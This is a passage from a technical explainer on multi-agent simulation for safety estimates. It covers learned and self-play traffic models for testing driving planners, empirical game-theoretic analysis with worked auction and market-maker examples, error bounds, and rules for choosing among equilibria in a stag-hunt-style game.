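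IDM traffic understated how well planners performed in some scenes. When the planner had to change lanes or turn, scores often fell less, or even rose, in SMART traffic. SMART cars respond to vehicles in neighboring lanes, so they can make room. The IDM planner gained up to 12 points in one type of scene, because in IDM traffic neither the planner nor the cars around it accounted for adjacent lanes.

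The largest changes came in a separate test of lane changes in dense traffic. PDM-Closed's score fell from 62 in IDM traffic to 46 in SMART traffic. CaRL, which had trained among IDM cars, fell from 66 to 29, dropping below PDM-Closed. Two imitation-trained planners fell from 61 to zero. In light traffic, CaRL had improved from 63 to 69. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that learned planners fail abruptly in conditions far from their training, while rule-based planners decline more smoothly, for example by giving up on the lane change.

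The dense-traffic test had only ten scenes, so one scene can move a planner's average by as much as 10 points. Some of the lane changes may also have been nearly impossible once the surrounding cars stopped leaving large gaps. Even so, a 37-point drop is a serious warning for anyone who trains and tests a planner against the same simple traffic model, because high scores may then only show that the planner has learned to exploit how passively the simulated cars drive.

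### A different learned model reverses the ranking

A month later, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced IDM with diffusion-based traffic in *nuPlan-R*. On Test14-hard, the score of Diffusion Planner, which imitates human drivers, rose from 68.83 to 75.70. PDM-Closed fell from 75.19 to 67.33, so Diffusion Planner overtook it. In SMART traffic, by contrast, Hagedorn and colleagues had found that Diffusion Planner fell from 68 to 63 and remained well behind PDM-Closed, which scored 74.

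The SMART result appears to be reproducible. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tested both planners on Test14-hard with SMART traffic and reported scores of 63.09 and 73.99. It also reports log-replay scores, which help explain the disagreement. The table combines these with the IDM and nuPlan-R scores from Peng and colleagues and the SMART scores from Hagedorn and colleagues.

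| Planner on Test14-hard | Log replay | IDM | SMART | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 65 | 75 | 74 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 66 | 76 | 72 | 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 70 | 60 | 58 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 76 | 69 | 63 | 76 |

The nuPlan-R scores are close to those for log replay, probably because much of the traffic in nuPlan-R is log replay. To save computing time and keep the simulation stable, Peng and colleagues let only a limited number of vehicles react. They select the vehicles that interact most with the planner's car, judging by distance, relative speed and direction, and all the others repeat their recorded paths. The reacting vehicles also receive a goal as input. If that goal comes from the recording, it would draw them back toward what the real drivers did.

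Replayed traffic favors a planner that imitates people. The replayed cars will behave sensibly around a planner that drives much as the original driver did, but they may obstruct or hit one that drives differently.

A useful check is to replay the original driver's route as if it were a planner, which both teams did. The replayed route can't react to anything, so it should score well only when the surrounding cars stay close to the recording. On Test14-hard, it scored 69 in IDM traffic, 64 in SMART traffic and 86 in nuPlan-R.

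A separate benchmark shows a similar pattern. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) tested five planners on Waymo's recordings with eight kinds of traffic. One of the planners was SMART itself, driving the car under test. It was the only planner that scored higher in replayed traffic than in IDM traffic, and it did so in both routine and difficult scenes.

Other differences may contribute. The reacting cars in nuPlan-R update their paths ten times a second, and Peng and colleagues smooth those paths afterwards. The SMART cars update theirs twice a second, and Hagedorn and colleagues always use SMART's most probable movement. An experiment in which the diffusion model controlled every vehicle would help separate these effects from the effect of log replay.

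For now, a developer's choice between PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner for difficult scenes depends on the traffic model, because PDM-Closed scores 11 points higher in SMART traffic and Diffusion Planner scores 8 points higher in nuPlan-R. Each research team has evidence that its traffic is more realistic than IDM, and both may be right, since two models can each improve on IDM and still produce different planner rankings. The teams do agree that on these scenes PDM-Closed, PDM-Hybrid and the IDM planner score higher in IDM traffic than in learned traffic.

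### Rare situations and new kinds of driver

Imitation works best in situations that occur often in the recordings. The training formula adds up errors over all examples, so a situation that appears once in 100,000 has almost no effect on the result. Safety tests are often about these rare situations. Some are missing from the recordings altogether. For example, Karnchanachari and colleagues left out heavy rain and night driving, and they instructed their drivers to drive safely.

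A small error can also put a simulated car in an unfamiliar situation, slightly off any path a person would have taken. The network then has fewer relevant examples for its next movement and may make a larger error. Researchers call this *covariate shift*. Hagedorn and colleagues tried to reduce it by slightly disturbing the recorded paths during training, so that their model would learn to continue from imperfect positions.

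Even a model that has learned the right probabilities can leave out rare behavior if it always takes the most probable action. Suppose the recorded partners in the game with Cautious and Fast agents are Fast a quarter of the time. If the system under test is always Cautious, the accident rate is 2.5 percent. An imitation that samples its actions from the learned probabilities will reproduce this rate. An imitation that always takes the most probable action will always be Cautious, so the simulated accident rate will be zero. SMART traffic has the same weakness if it always uses the most probable movement.

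Imitation is even less useful for simulating agents that don't exist yet. In nuPlan, people drove the recording cars at all times, because Karnchanachari and colleagues didn't want planners to copy the flaws of automated driving. The recordings therefore can't show how two new self-driving systems would treat each other. A learned traffic model can respond to a new system, but its responses are based on how people treated the drivers they met when the data was recorded.

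In the invented game, suppose a new system is always Fast. Copies of the recorded partners are still Fast a quarter of the time, which gives an accident rate of 12.5 percent. If real partners adapt by playing their best response, they become Fast too, and the rate is 20 percent. The Lucas critique therefore applies to copied behavior as much as to hand-written rules.

Modelers can cover some of these cases by inventing a range of drivers. In their 2026 benchmark, Distelzweig and colleagues trained a single network that can drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, depending on the weights it receives for different goals. In randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed outscored a planner trained by trial and error when the traffic was IDM, SMART or log replay, but scored lower than that planner in all three invented styles. Cautious traffic produced the lowest scores for both, and it affected PDM-Closed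 more because yielding cars blocked its way and it couldn't negotiate a way past them. Modelers can use these styles to find a planner's weaknesses, but not to estimate how many drivers of each kind it will meet.

### Self-play anchored to human driving

In *self-play*, one program controls every car and improves by trial and error. It encounters far more situations than any recording contains, including the consequences of its own mistakes. But a program that trains only with copies of itself can learn driving habits that work among those copies and confuse people. A possible remedy is to penalize the program during self-play for departing too far from human behavior.

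Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a small imitation model $\tau$ on 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new driving program $\pi$ by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. To the usual training loss they added a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big].$$

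$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the program's action probabilities are from those of the imitation model, or *anchor*. It is largest when the program almost never does something the anchor often does. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers situations $o$ that arise during self-play, so the anchor guides the program even in situations missing from the recordings.

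Cornelisse and colleagues tested the result in 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic. A replayed car can hit a vehicle that is not at fault, so they separately counted the collisions that the program caused. It caused a collision in 0.7 percent of scenes, compared with 2.1 percent for self-play without the anchor. A SMART model with extra training in simulation caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes when it had learned from 52 days of driving, and in 12.5 percent when it had learned from only 30 minutes.

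With the anchor, the program also kept longer distances, yielded at intersections, and took an average of 64 time steps to finish a trip instead of 38. The share of at-fault collisions with an impact above 15 miles per hour was 2.0 percent for anchored programs and 23.3 percent for unanchored ones.

For a modeler who needs background traffic, how these cars interact with each other matters just as much. When a single program controlled every car, the collision rate was 6.1 percent for the SMART model trained on 52 days of driving and 0.2 percent for the program with the 30-minute anchor. Simulated traffic that crashes on its own can make a planner's surroundings look more dangerous than they are. SMART was still closer to recorded driving, with a realism score of 0.755 compared with 0.725 for the anchored program and 0.680 for plain self-play.

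Chang and colleagues anchored self-play to a large model of the SMART type and used the resulting cars to test 38 planners. The simulation ran about ten times as fast as one with SMART. Planners' scores in this traffic correlated less with their log-replay scores than their scores in traffic from a leading imitation model did. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more realistic reactions. The lower correlation is only weak evidence of realism. Their interpretation is plausible, since cars in log replay can't react at all, but traffic that reacts in ways no human driver would could also lower the correlation.

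Anchored self-play only partly solves the problems of imitation. In Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment, the rate of at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent in 200 especially difficult scenes, although some of these collisions may have been unavoidable because replayed cars cut in abruptly. The researchers tested compatibility with people only through log replay and IDM traffic, and they say it is an open question whether the results would carry over to real roads.

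Their "human" data may also include some automated driving. It comes from the path of the recording car in Waymo's dataset, and Karnchanachari and colleagues list that dataset among those that mix manual and automated driving.

Self-play can also bias estimates of how often accidents happen. Real drivers misjudge gaps and look away from the road. The self-play reward penalizes every collision, so training tends to remove such mistakes from the background traffic, even where the anchor has copied them. A planner tested among these unusually careful drivers could have a lower accident rate than it would on a real street.

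## Equilibrium over a chosen set of strategies

Hand-written and imitated agents behave the same way even when their circumstances change. *Empirical game-theoretic analysis* (EGTA) lets them adapt. The modeler gives the simulated agents a set of strategies, uses simulations to estimate each strategy's payoff against the others, and predicts that the agents will settle on a Nash equilibrium. Wang and colleagues used this method to find out how traders would respond to a spoofer.

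Wellman and colleagues present EGTA as a remedy for the excessive flexibility of simulation. Because of this flexibility, a simulated disaster may show only that the modeler chose disastrous behavior. Early advocates of agent-based modeling tended to avoid assuming strict rationality and equilibrium, and preferred agents that evolve or adapt. EGTA does assume rational agents, though their rationality can be approximate or limited. Modelers can use traditional game theory to work out what such agents would do only in situations simple enough to describe in equations. With EGTA, they simulate the complicated situation and apply game theory only to a table of the results.

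### From simulator to equilibrium

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with an auction. Three bidders compete for three goods, which the auctioneer sells one after another. In each round the bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder knows what the goods are worth to them but not to the others. A complete strategy would specify a bid for every possible valuation and every history of earlier rounds, so there are far too many strategies to examine.

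The modeler first chooses a few candidate strategies. Here, each strategy is to bid a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of the goods the bidder has already won. A lower bid wins less often but leaves more profit when it wins.

The next step is to simulate the strategy profiles. Three bidders with three strategies each can form 27 profiles, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only the number using each fraction matters. That leaves 10 distinct profiles. Wellman and colleagues ran each one 10,000 times and averaged the payoffs. The result is an *empirical game*, a payoff table over a limited set of strategies, estimated by running the simulator.

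| Fractions bid by the other two | Payoff from bidding 0.3 | Payoff from bidding 0.5 | Payoff from bidding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

The modeler then solves the table by *iterated dominance*, which means eliminating dominated strategies one after another. One strategy *dominates* another if it earns more whatever the other agents do. Bidding 0.5 earns more than bidding 0.7 in every row, so no bidder who cares about payoffs should bid 0.7. The modeler removes that strategy and the three rows in which a rival uses it. In the remaining rows, 0.3 always earns more than 0.5, by 51.5 to 44.2, 44.7 to 40.9, and 36.9 to 36.8. Only 0.3 remains, so the table's single equilibrium is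 for everyone to bid 0.3. The modeler has to eliminate 0.7 first because 0.5 earns more than 0.3 in the last two rows of the full table.

Many tables can't be solved by elimination alone. A common numerical method is to start with a mixture of strategies, increase the share of those that earn more than average, and repeat until the shares stop changing. Researchers run it from several starting points because it can fail to converge and a game can have several equilibria.

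A solution also has to pass *deviation testing*, in which one agent tries a strategy from outside the solution while the others keep theirs. Testing a bid of 0.4 against the equilibrium takes only one new profile, with one bidder at 0.4 and two at 0.3. Wellman and colleagues simulated this profile 10,000 times, and the bidder at 0.4 earned 50.48, less than the 51.5 from staying at 0.3. If 0.4 had earned more, the modeler would have added it to the table, simulated the missing profiles and solved the game again. The process ends when no available strategy offers a worthwhile gain. Modelers can write the new strategies themselves or have a program search for them.

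The auction needs at least one more test, because its equilibrium is at the lowest fraction on the menu and the table doesn't show whether a bidder at 0.2 would earn even more.

The solution also depends on the environment. Wellman and colleagues simulated a version with five bidders, in which each earns 37.6 if they all bid 0.3. A bidder who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2, so the equilibrium of the three-bidder auction is not an equilibrium with five bidders.

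### Error from too few runs

Each payoff in the table is an average over a limited number of runs, so a small error can change the set of equilibria. If the payoff estimated at 36.8 were actually higher than the one estimated at 36.9, bidding 0.5 would be the best response to two rivals who bid 0.5, and the auction would have a second equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the same bidders would win the same goods, but the seller's revenue would be two-thirds higher.

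More simulation reduces this kind of error, and *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) bounds the effect of the error that remains. The paper calls an estimated game with payoffs $\hat u$ a *uniform $\varepsilon$-approximation* of the true game, with payoffs $u$, if no payoff is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ for any agent in any profile. Every equilibrium of the true game is then a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the estimated game, meaning that under the estimated payoffs no agent can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating.

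The proof is short. The payoff from a mixed profile is a weighted average of payoffs from pure profiles, so it is also wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\sigma$ be an equilibrium of the true game, and suppose agent $i$ considers switching to $s_i'$. The estimated gain is largest when the estimate is $\varepsilon$ too high for the new strategy and $\varepsilon$ too low for the old one:

$$\hat u_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i}) - \hat u_i(\sigma) \;\le\; \big[u_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i}) + \varepsilon\big] - \big[u_i(\sigma) - \varepsilon\big] \;\le\; 2\varepsilon.$$

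The last step holds because the true gain from leaving an equilibrium is zero or less. By the same argument, a profile with an estimated regret of up to $2\varepsilon$ has a true regret of at most $4\varepsilon$. A list of every profile with an estimated regret of up to $2\varepsilon$ will therefore include all the true equilibria, and any other profiles on it will be approximate equilibria.

How many runs this takes depends on the range of possible payoffs $c$, the number of payoffs to estimate $K$, and the acceptable probability $\delta$ that some estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Wellman and colleagues give a sufficient number of runs per profile:

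$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

The auction table has 18 payoffs. If the payoff from a single run can vary by up to 100 points, about 33,000 runs per profile are enough to keep every error below 1 point with 95 percent probability. Separating 36.9 from 36.8 requires errors below 0.05, which would take about 13 million runs per profile. Table size matters less in this formula, since doubling the number of payoffs increases the runs per profile only slightly.

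The formula covers the worst case, and estimates are often much better. In a small auction with two bidders, Wellman and colleagues ran each profile only 20 times. A version of the bound that accounts for how much payoffs vary allowed for errors of about 5.6 points, but the equilibrium they found had a true regret of 0.01.

*Bootstrapping* can give a more realistic estimate. The researcher repeatedly draws new samples from the payoffs already recorded, rebuilds the table from each sample, and recalculates the regret. In this example, the average regret over 50 such tables was 0.24. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that bootstrapping can be too optimistic when the data are skewed or contain outliers. This is a serious drawback for safety work, because a rare, severe accident is an outlier, and an accident that never occurred in the original runs can't appear in the new samples.

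Even a tight bound on regret doesn't limit the error in a harm estimate. When all three bidders in the auction bid 0.5, each could gain only 0.1 by switching to 0.3. A modeler who accepts a regret of 0.1 must accept both this profile and the equilibrium at 0.3, even though the seller's revenue differs greatly between them. A safety estimate should cover the harm in all the approximate equilibria, since a modeler can't tell from the simulations which of them is exact.

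### Error from missing strategies

More runs don't help if the chosen set lacks a strategy that real agents would use. Wellman and colleagues describe a two-player game that shows how misleading such an omission can be. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 points respectively, whatever the other player does. Strategy 4 earns 4 points against strategy 1, 6 against strategy 2, 8 against strategy 3, and 4 against itself.

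Suppose a modeler starts with strategy 1 and adds the others in order. With only strategy 1, both players use it, and each could gain 3 points by switching to the missing strategy 4. After the modeler adds strategy 2, both players use that, and the possible gain rises to 4 points. Adding strategy 3 raises it to 5. At each of these stages, the empirical game has an equilibrium with no apparent regret, while the true regret grows. The true regret falls to zero only when the modeler adds strategy 4.

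The error from leaving out strategies can't be bounded the way sampling error can. Even if strategy 4 earned 8 million points against strategy 3, every simulation of the first three strategies would give the same results. Adding strategies can expose regret in an old solution but can never reduce it, so EGTA can refute a proposed equilibrium but can confirm it only for the chosen strategies. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that theory offers little guidance on how a solution for a chosen set relates to the full game, and that confidence usually rests on experimental evidence.

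In the game with Cautious and Fast agents, no profile has an accident rate above 20 percent. Suppose there is also a Reckless strategy that always earns one point more than the better of the other two, and that two Reckless agents have an accident rate of 30 percent. Both agents will then choose Reckless. A modeler who leaves out Reckless could simulate the other profiles many times and still report a maximum accident rate that is too low.

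### A market with and without a market maker

Researchers can use EGTA to compare two versions of an environment by solving for the agents' behavior in each. A study of *market makers* shows the benefit of this. A market maker continually offers to buy and sell an asset, and profits from the difference between the two prices, called the *spread*.

A small example shows how this can help other traders. Two buyers value a unit at \$10 and \$6, and two sellers have costs of \$8 and \$4. Total gains are largest, at \$6, if only the \$10 buyer and the \$4 seller trade. But if the \$10 buyer meets the \$8 seller first, and the \$6 buyer then meets the \$4 seller, the two trades create only \$4. A market maker that buys at \$6.50 and sells at \$7.50 prevents this by trading with the \$10 buyer and the \$4 seller. It keeps \$1 and leaves them \$5. In a third of the possible orders of arrival, however,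 the traders would have found the best match without the market maker, so its dollar comes out of their gains.

Wah, Wright and Wellman (2017) studied this trade-off in *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions*, using 30 simulated environments with 25 or 66 investors. The environments also differed in how long the trading session lasted, how often investors could trade, how much the asset's value fluctuated, and how much investors disagreed about its worth. Investors could choose among 13 versions of the zero-intelligence rule or not trade, and the market maker could choose among seven strategies.

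A game with 25 investors and 13 strategies has about 1.9 billion distinct profiles. Wah and colleagues approximated this game with a five-player game, which has 6,188. To estimate the payoff to one investor, they simulated that investor individually and let each of the other four players stand for six investors with the same strategy. They concentrated on promising profiles and simulated each one they used at least 20,000 times. They looked for equilibria within small groups of strategies, then tested whether any strategy outside the group would earn more.

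They solved every environment with and without a market maker. Total welfare, meaning the investors' gains plus the market maker's profit, was higher with the market maker in all but four comparisons. The exceptions were small and all occurred in markets with 66 investors.

The effect on the investors themselves was ambiguous. Of the 18 environments with 25 investors, they clearly gained in nine and lost in two. In the other seven, whether they gained or lost depended on which equilibria Wah and colleagues compared. The table shows how investors' behavior changed in two environments, with a range where there was more than one equilibrium.

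| Environment and outcome | Without market maker | With market maker |
|---|---|---|
| **25 investors, short session** | | |
| Investors' total gains | 1,041 to 1,351 | 1,593 to 1,596 |
| Market maker's profit | none | 285 to 320 |
| Average profit an investor demands per trade | 371 to 750 | 115 to 164 |
| **66 investors, session 12 times as long** | | |
| Investors' total gains | 33,741 | 32,765 |
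| Market maker's profit | none | 3,279 |
| Average profit an investor demands per trade | 267 | 135 |

In both cases, investors demanded much less profit per trade when a market maker was present. Wah and colleagues explain that investors who leave an order in the book risk trading with a later arrival who has newer information, so they protect themselves by asking for a better price. A market maker reduces this risk. In the small market, investors gained overall. In the larger one, where investors had more time to find good trades on their own, total welfare rose, but the market maker took more than the increase, so investors lost overall.

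If the investors' behavior had been fixed, those in the larger market would have kept demanding an average profit of 267 to protect against a risk that was now smaller. Solving again lets them adjust, so the comparison includes both the market maker's direct effect and the investors' response. That response can reverse the result, as it did in the earlier example of a safeguard for Cautious and Fast agents.

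Cheng (2020), in *Agent-based Models for Analyzing Strategic Adaptations to Government Regulation*, found that adaptation can make a rule look better or worse. In Cheng's models, the Basel banking regulations largely improved financial stability once banks adapted to them, although critics had called the regulations too simplistic and even counterproductive. Cheng also studied US rules that let companies trade emissions credits. Trading made it cheaper to reduce pollution, as intended, but firms also used it to coordinate price increases, which raised costs for consumers.

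Wah and colleagues found more consistent benefits when market makers competed. Investors did better with two market makers than with one or none in all seven environments tested, and the spread between the best buying and selling prices was narrower with two than with one. They also found that a market maker usually narrowed this spread and sped up trades, even in some markets where investors lost money, so these common measures of market quality were poor substitutes for measuring investors' gains directly.

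The five-player approximation introduced some error. In one environment with four market makers, their combined profit was zero or slightly positive in the approximation but slightly negative when Wah and colleagues simulated the full market. They caution that they may not have found every equilibrium, and that better trading strategies could change the results.

An earlier version of the study suggests that this last concern is justified. In *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wah and Wellman (2015) gave investors 12 versions of the zero-intelligence rule, none of which demanded a profit between 250 and 500 on each trade. The 2017 study added a version that did, and it made up more than half the mixture in 24 of the 43 equilibria without a market maker.

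Some of the conclusions changed too. In the 2015 study, the market maker reduced investors' gains from 13,639 to 12,556 in the market with 25 investors and a session of 12,000 time steps. In the corresponding market in the 2017 study, it raised them from 11,669 to about 11,900 or 12,000. The new strategies may not fully explain the change, because the 2017 study also changed how investors arrive and ran more simulations. Still, the 2015 equilibria had passed every deviation test possible with the chosen set of strategies, which lacked one that turned out to be among the most successful.

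### Whether real agents reach equilibrium

The main objection to EGTA is that real agents may not be in equilibrium. They may still be learning, may copy one another, or may pursue something other than the payoffs in the table. Epstein, an advocate of agent-based modeling, sees the ability of such models to separate individual rationality from large-scale equilibrium as an advantage, and suggests using laboratory findings on how people behave to help choose among competing models. Chen's programmed agents, which followed a stable cooperative plan, were a poor guide to the language models' losses.

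A defender of EGTA can reply that its main use is to filter out behavior that wouldn't last, which doesn't require perfect rationality. If all three bidders in the auction bid 0.7, each earns 22.0 and could earn 29.9 by switching to 0.5. A company that deployed such a bidder would have a strong reason to change it. A safety conclusion that depends on everyone continuing to bid 0.7 is therefore doubtful, even if all three bidders do so today. Wah and colleagues similarly assume that, although each investor follows a simple rule with fixed settings, the community of investors eventually arrives at settings that form an equilibrium.

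This reply is most convincing when owners can measure their agents' payoffs, try alternatives, and replace an agent that does badly, as trading firms routinely do. It is less convincing when an owner rarely updates an agent or can't tell how much better another strategy would do. Even when owners adapt, they take time to do so, and accidents can happen before they finish. An equilibrium is therefore better suited to predicting the lasting effects of a market rule than the number of accidents in the first month after a new system's release.

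The filter also works poorly when most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose both agents in the invented game intend to be Cautious but play Fast by mistake one time in ten. Each earns an average of 3.53 and could earn 3.60 by eliminating its own mistakes. An owner might not notice a loss of 2 percent, or might decide that fixing it would cost too much. But the mistakes also raise the accident rate from zero to 2 percent, and a modeler who assumes an exact equilibrium could miss these accidents.

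## When the game has several equilibria

Even a perfect payoff table may not lead to a single prediction, because a game can have more than one equilibrium. The game with Cautious and Fast agents has three. If the other agent plays Cautious with probability $x$, an agent can expect

$$u(\text{Cautious}) = 4x, \qquad u(\text{Fast}) = 3x + 2(1-x) = 2 + x.$$

Two Cautious agents are in equilibrium because each earns 4 and would earn 3 by switching to Fast. Two Fast agents are also in equilibrium because each earns 2 and would earn nothing by switching to Cautious. The third equilibrium is the mixture from the earlier safeguard example, at $x = 2/3$, where both strategies earn 2.67. The accident rate is 0 when both agents are Cautious, 20 percent when both are Fast, and about 6.7 percent in the mixture.

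*Equilibrium selection* means choosing one equilibrium as the prediction when a game has several. Game theorists have proposed many rules for this, and the rules don't all choose the same one even in this small game.

| Selection rule | Prediction for the invented game | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Both Cautious | 0% |
| Risk dominance | Both Fast | 20% |
| Replicator dynamics | Both Fast, unless more than two-thirds start as Cautious | 20% or 0% |
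| Stochastic stability | Both Fast almost all the time | about 20% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Each Fast about 80% of the time, at one level of rationality | 16% |
| Maximum entropy | Each Fast one time in three | 6.7% |
| α-Rank with strong selection | Both Fast almost all the time | about 20% |

The game is a version of the *stag hunt*, in which cooperation gives the highest payoff, but only if the other agent cooperates too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for language models, uses the stag hunt to represent the adoption of safe practices and the prisoner's dilemma to represent capability races. In a prisoner's dilemma, the harmful choice gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to make it. Modeling a situation as a prisoner's dilemma therefore rules out a safe equilibrium.

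### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed the two classic criteria in a 1988 book. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every agent earns more in it. Two Cautious agents earn 4 each and two Fast agents earn 2 each, so Cautious is the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Predicting it is reasonable if the agents can count on each other to aim for the better outcome, for example because they can communicate or the same company designed them.

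*Risk dominance* is a better guide when the agents are unsure of each other. It compares what an agent loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium, which is 1 for Cautious and 2 for Fast. In a game with two agents and two strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two agents' losses. The product is $1 \times 1 = 1$ for Cautious and $2 \times 2 = 4$ for Fast, so Fast is risk-dominant. A quicker test for symmetric games is to compare how well each strategy does against an opponent that is equally likely to play either. Fast earns 2.5 against such an opponent and Cautious earns 2.

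"Risk" here means the risk to an agent's own payoff if the other agent doesn't do its part, not the risk of an accident. In this game, the choice that protects an agent's own payoff endangers everyone else.

### Selection by adaptation

Other rules start from a process by which agents change their behavior, and predict the equilibrium to which it leads. In *replicator dynamics*, a population changes in the same way as the mixture in EGTA's numerical method, with above-average strategies gaining share. For the invented game, the share of Cautious agents changes at the rate

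$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(3x-2).$$

The rate is negative when $x$ is below two-thirds and positive when it is above. A population that starts with 60 percent Cautious agents ends up entirely Fast, and one that starts with 70 percent ends up entirely Cautious. The mixed equilibrium is at exactly two-thirds, so any small disturbance pushes the population away from it. Two-thirds of the possible starting shares lead to Fast, but this gives Fast a two-thirds probability only if every starting share is equally likely. A modeler who knows that 90 percent of agents are Cautious today should predict that they will stay Cautious.

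*Stochastic stability* removes this dependence on the starting point by adding occasional mistakes. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studies agents that respond to incomplete information about past play and sometimes err. In the long run, when mistakes are very rare, the agents typically spend almost all their time in one equilibrium. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) proves for a similar process that this is the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric games like the stag hunt.

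Suppose 20 agents play the invented game repeatedly. In each round, every agent plays the best response to the previous round's shares of Cautious and Fast, but has a 5 percent chance of choosing the other strategy by mistake. If all of them are Cautious, at least seven must make a mistake in the same round to push the share of Fast above one-third, after which everyone switches. The chance of this is about 1 in 29,000 per round. Switching back takes at least 14 mistakes in the same round, and the chance of that is about 1 in 56 trillion.

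This prediction can take a very long time to come true. If the agents make mistakes 1 percent of the time, a Cautious group will stay Cautious for about 1.4 billion rounds on average. A safety estimate for the next year should then depend on where the agents start. The prediction also requires mistakes to be about equally common in both states. If the agents erred 0.5 percent of the time when all were Cautious and 10 percent of the time when all were Fast, the group would be more than 30 times as likely to leave Fast in a given round as to leave Cautious, and would spend most of its time Cautious.

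Which equilibrium agents reach also depends on their attitude to risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that in large populations, sufficiently risk-seeking agents select the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while sufficiently risk-averse agents select the one with the best worst-case payoff. In the invented game, Fast always earns at least 2 and Cautious can earn nothing, so sufficiently risk-averse agents choose Fast and cause accidents.

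*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports the same pattern in agents trained on a repeated stag hunt. Both agents earn 4 if they hunt stag together, an agent that hunts hare always earns 2, and an agent that hunts stag alone earns nothing. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned a team total of about 60, while the most risk-averse learned to hunt hare and earned about 20. Risk dominance favors neither choice here, because both earn 2 on average against an opponent that picks at random. A single training parameter decided the outcome, and a modeler might have set it without considering equilibrium selection.

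### Quantal response, maximum entropy and α-Rank

A *quantal response equilibrium* allows for agents that are only approximately rational. In its most common form, an agent chooses better strategies more often, but not always:

$$\Pr(\text{Cautious}) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, u(\text{Cautious})}}{e^{\kappa\, u(\text{Cautious})} + e^{\kappa\, u(\text{Fast})}}.$$

At $\kappa = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\kappa$ grows it comes closer to always playing a best response. In equilibrium, the agents' choice probabilities must be consistent with the payoffs they produce. At $\kappa = 1$ the invented game has one solution, in which each agent is Cautious about 20 percent of the time and the accident rate is 16 percent. At $\kappa = 4$ the game again has three solutions. In one, both agents are almost always Fast, and in another, both are Cautious about 98 percent of the time. Researchers can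 choose among the solutions by starting from random play and following the solution as $\kappa$ increases, which leads to the Fast solution in this game.

This approach has an advantage for safety work even when it does not settle the selection problem. The nearly Cautious solution has an accident rate of about 0.5 percent, whereas the exact equilibrium has no accidents. However, the modeler needs evidence about the value of $\kappa$, which the payoff table does not provide.

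The *maximum-entropy* rule selects the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly over the strategies. Wellman and colleagues describe its use in Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to rank strategies. Nash averaging scores each strategy by its regret when the other players play the selected equilibrium. This works well in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff. In the invented game, the rule selects the unstable mixture, against which Cautious and Fast have the same score. Adapting agents would move away from this mixture, so 6.7 percent is a poor forecast of the accident rate.

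*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that models competition between strategies as a random process. Each role in the game has a population of $m$ individuals that all use one strategy, until a mutant with a different strategy appears. The mutant's strategy then either takes over its population or dies out. If the mutant earns $\Delta$ more than the current strategy, the probability that it takes over is

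$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha \Delta}}{1 - e^{-\alpha m \Delta}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of selection. A low $\alpha$ lets weak mutants succeed fairly often, while a high one lets almost none succeed. The share of time that the process spends in each profile over the long run is unique, so the method always gives one answer.

In the invented game, a Fast mutant among Cautious agents has $\Delta = -1$ and a Cautious mutant among Fast agents has $\Delta = -2$, so the process spends $e^{\alpha(m-1)}$ times as long with both populations Fast as with both Cautious. For $m = 51$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this ratio is about 148 and the average accident rate is 19.9 percent. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.02 reduces the ratio to 2.7 and the accident rate to 13.9 percent. Wellman and colleagues describe a procedure that tries a range of $\alpha$ values until the ranking of strategies stops changing,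 and *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) uses the largest value that a computer's numerical precision allows. Both are sensible ways to rank strategies, but neither measures how strongly success affects which strategies real developers adopt, so they are a weak basis for an accident rate.

### Models of an AI development race

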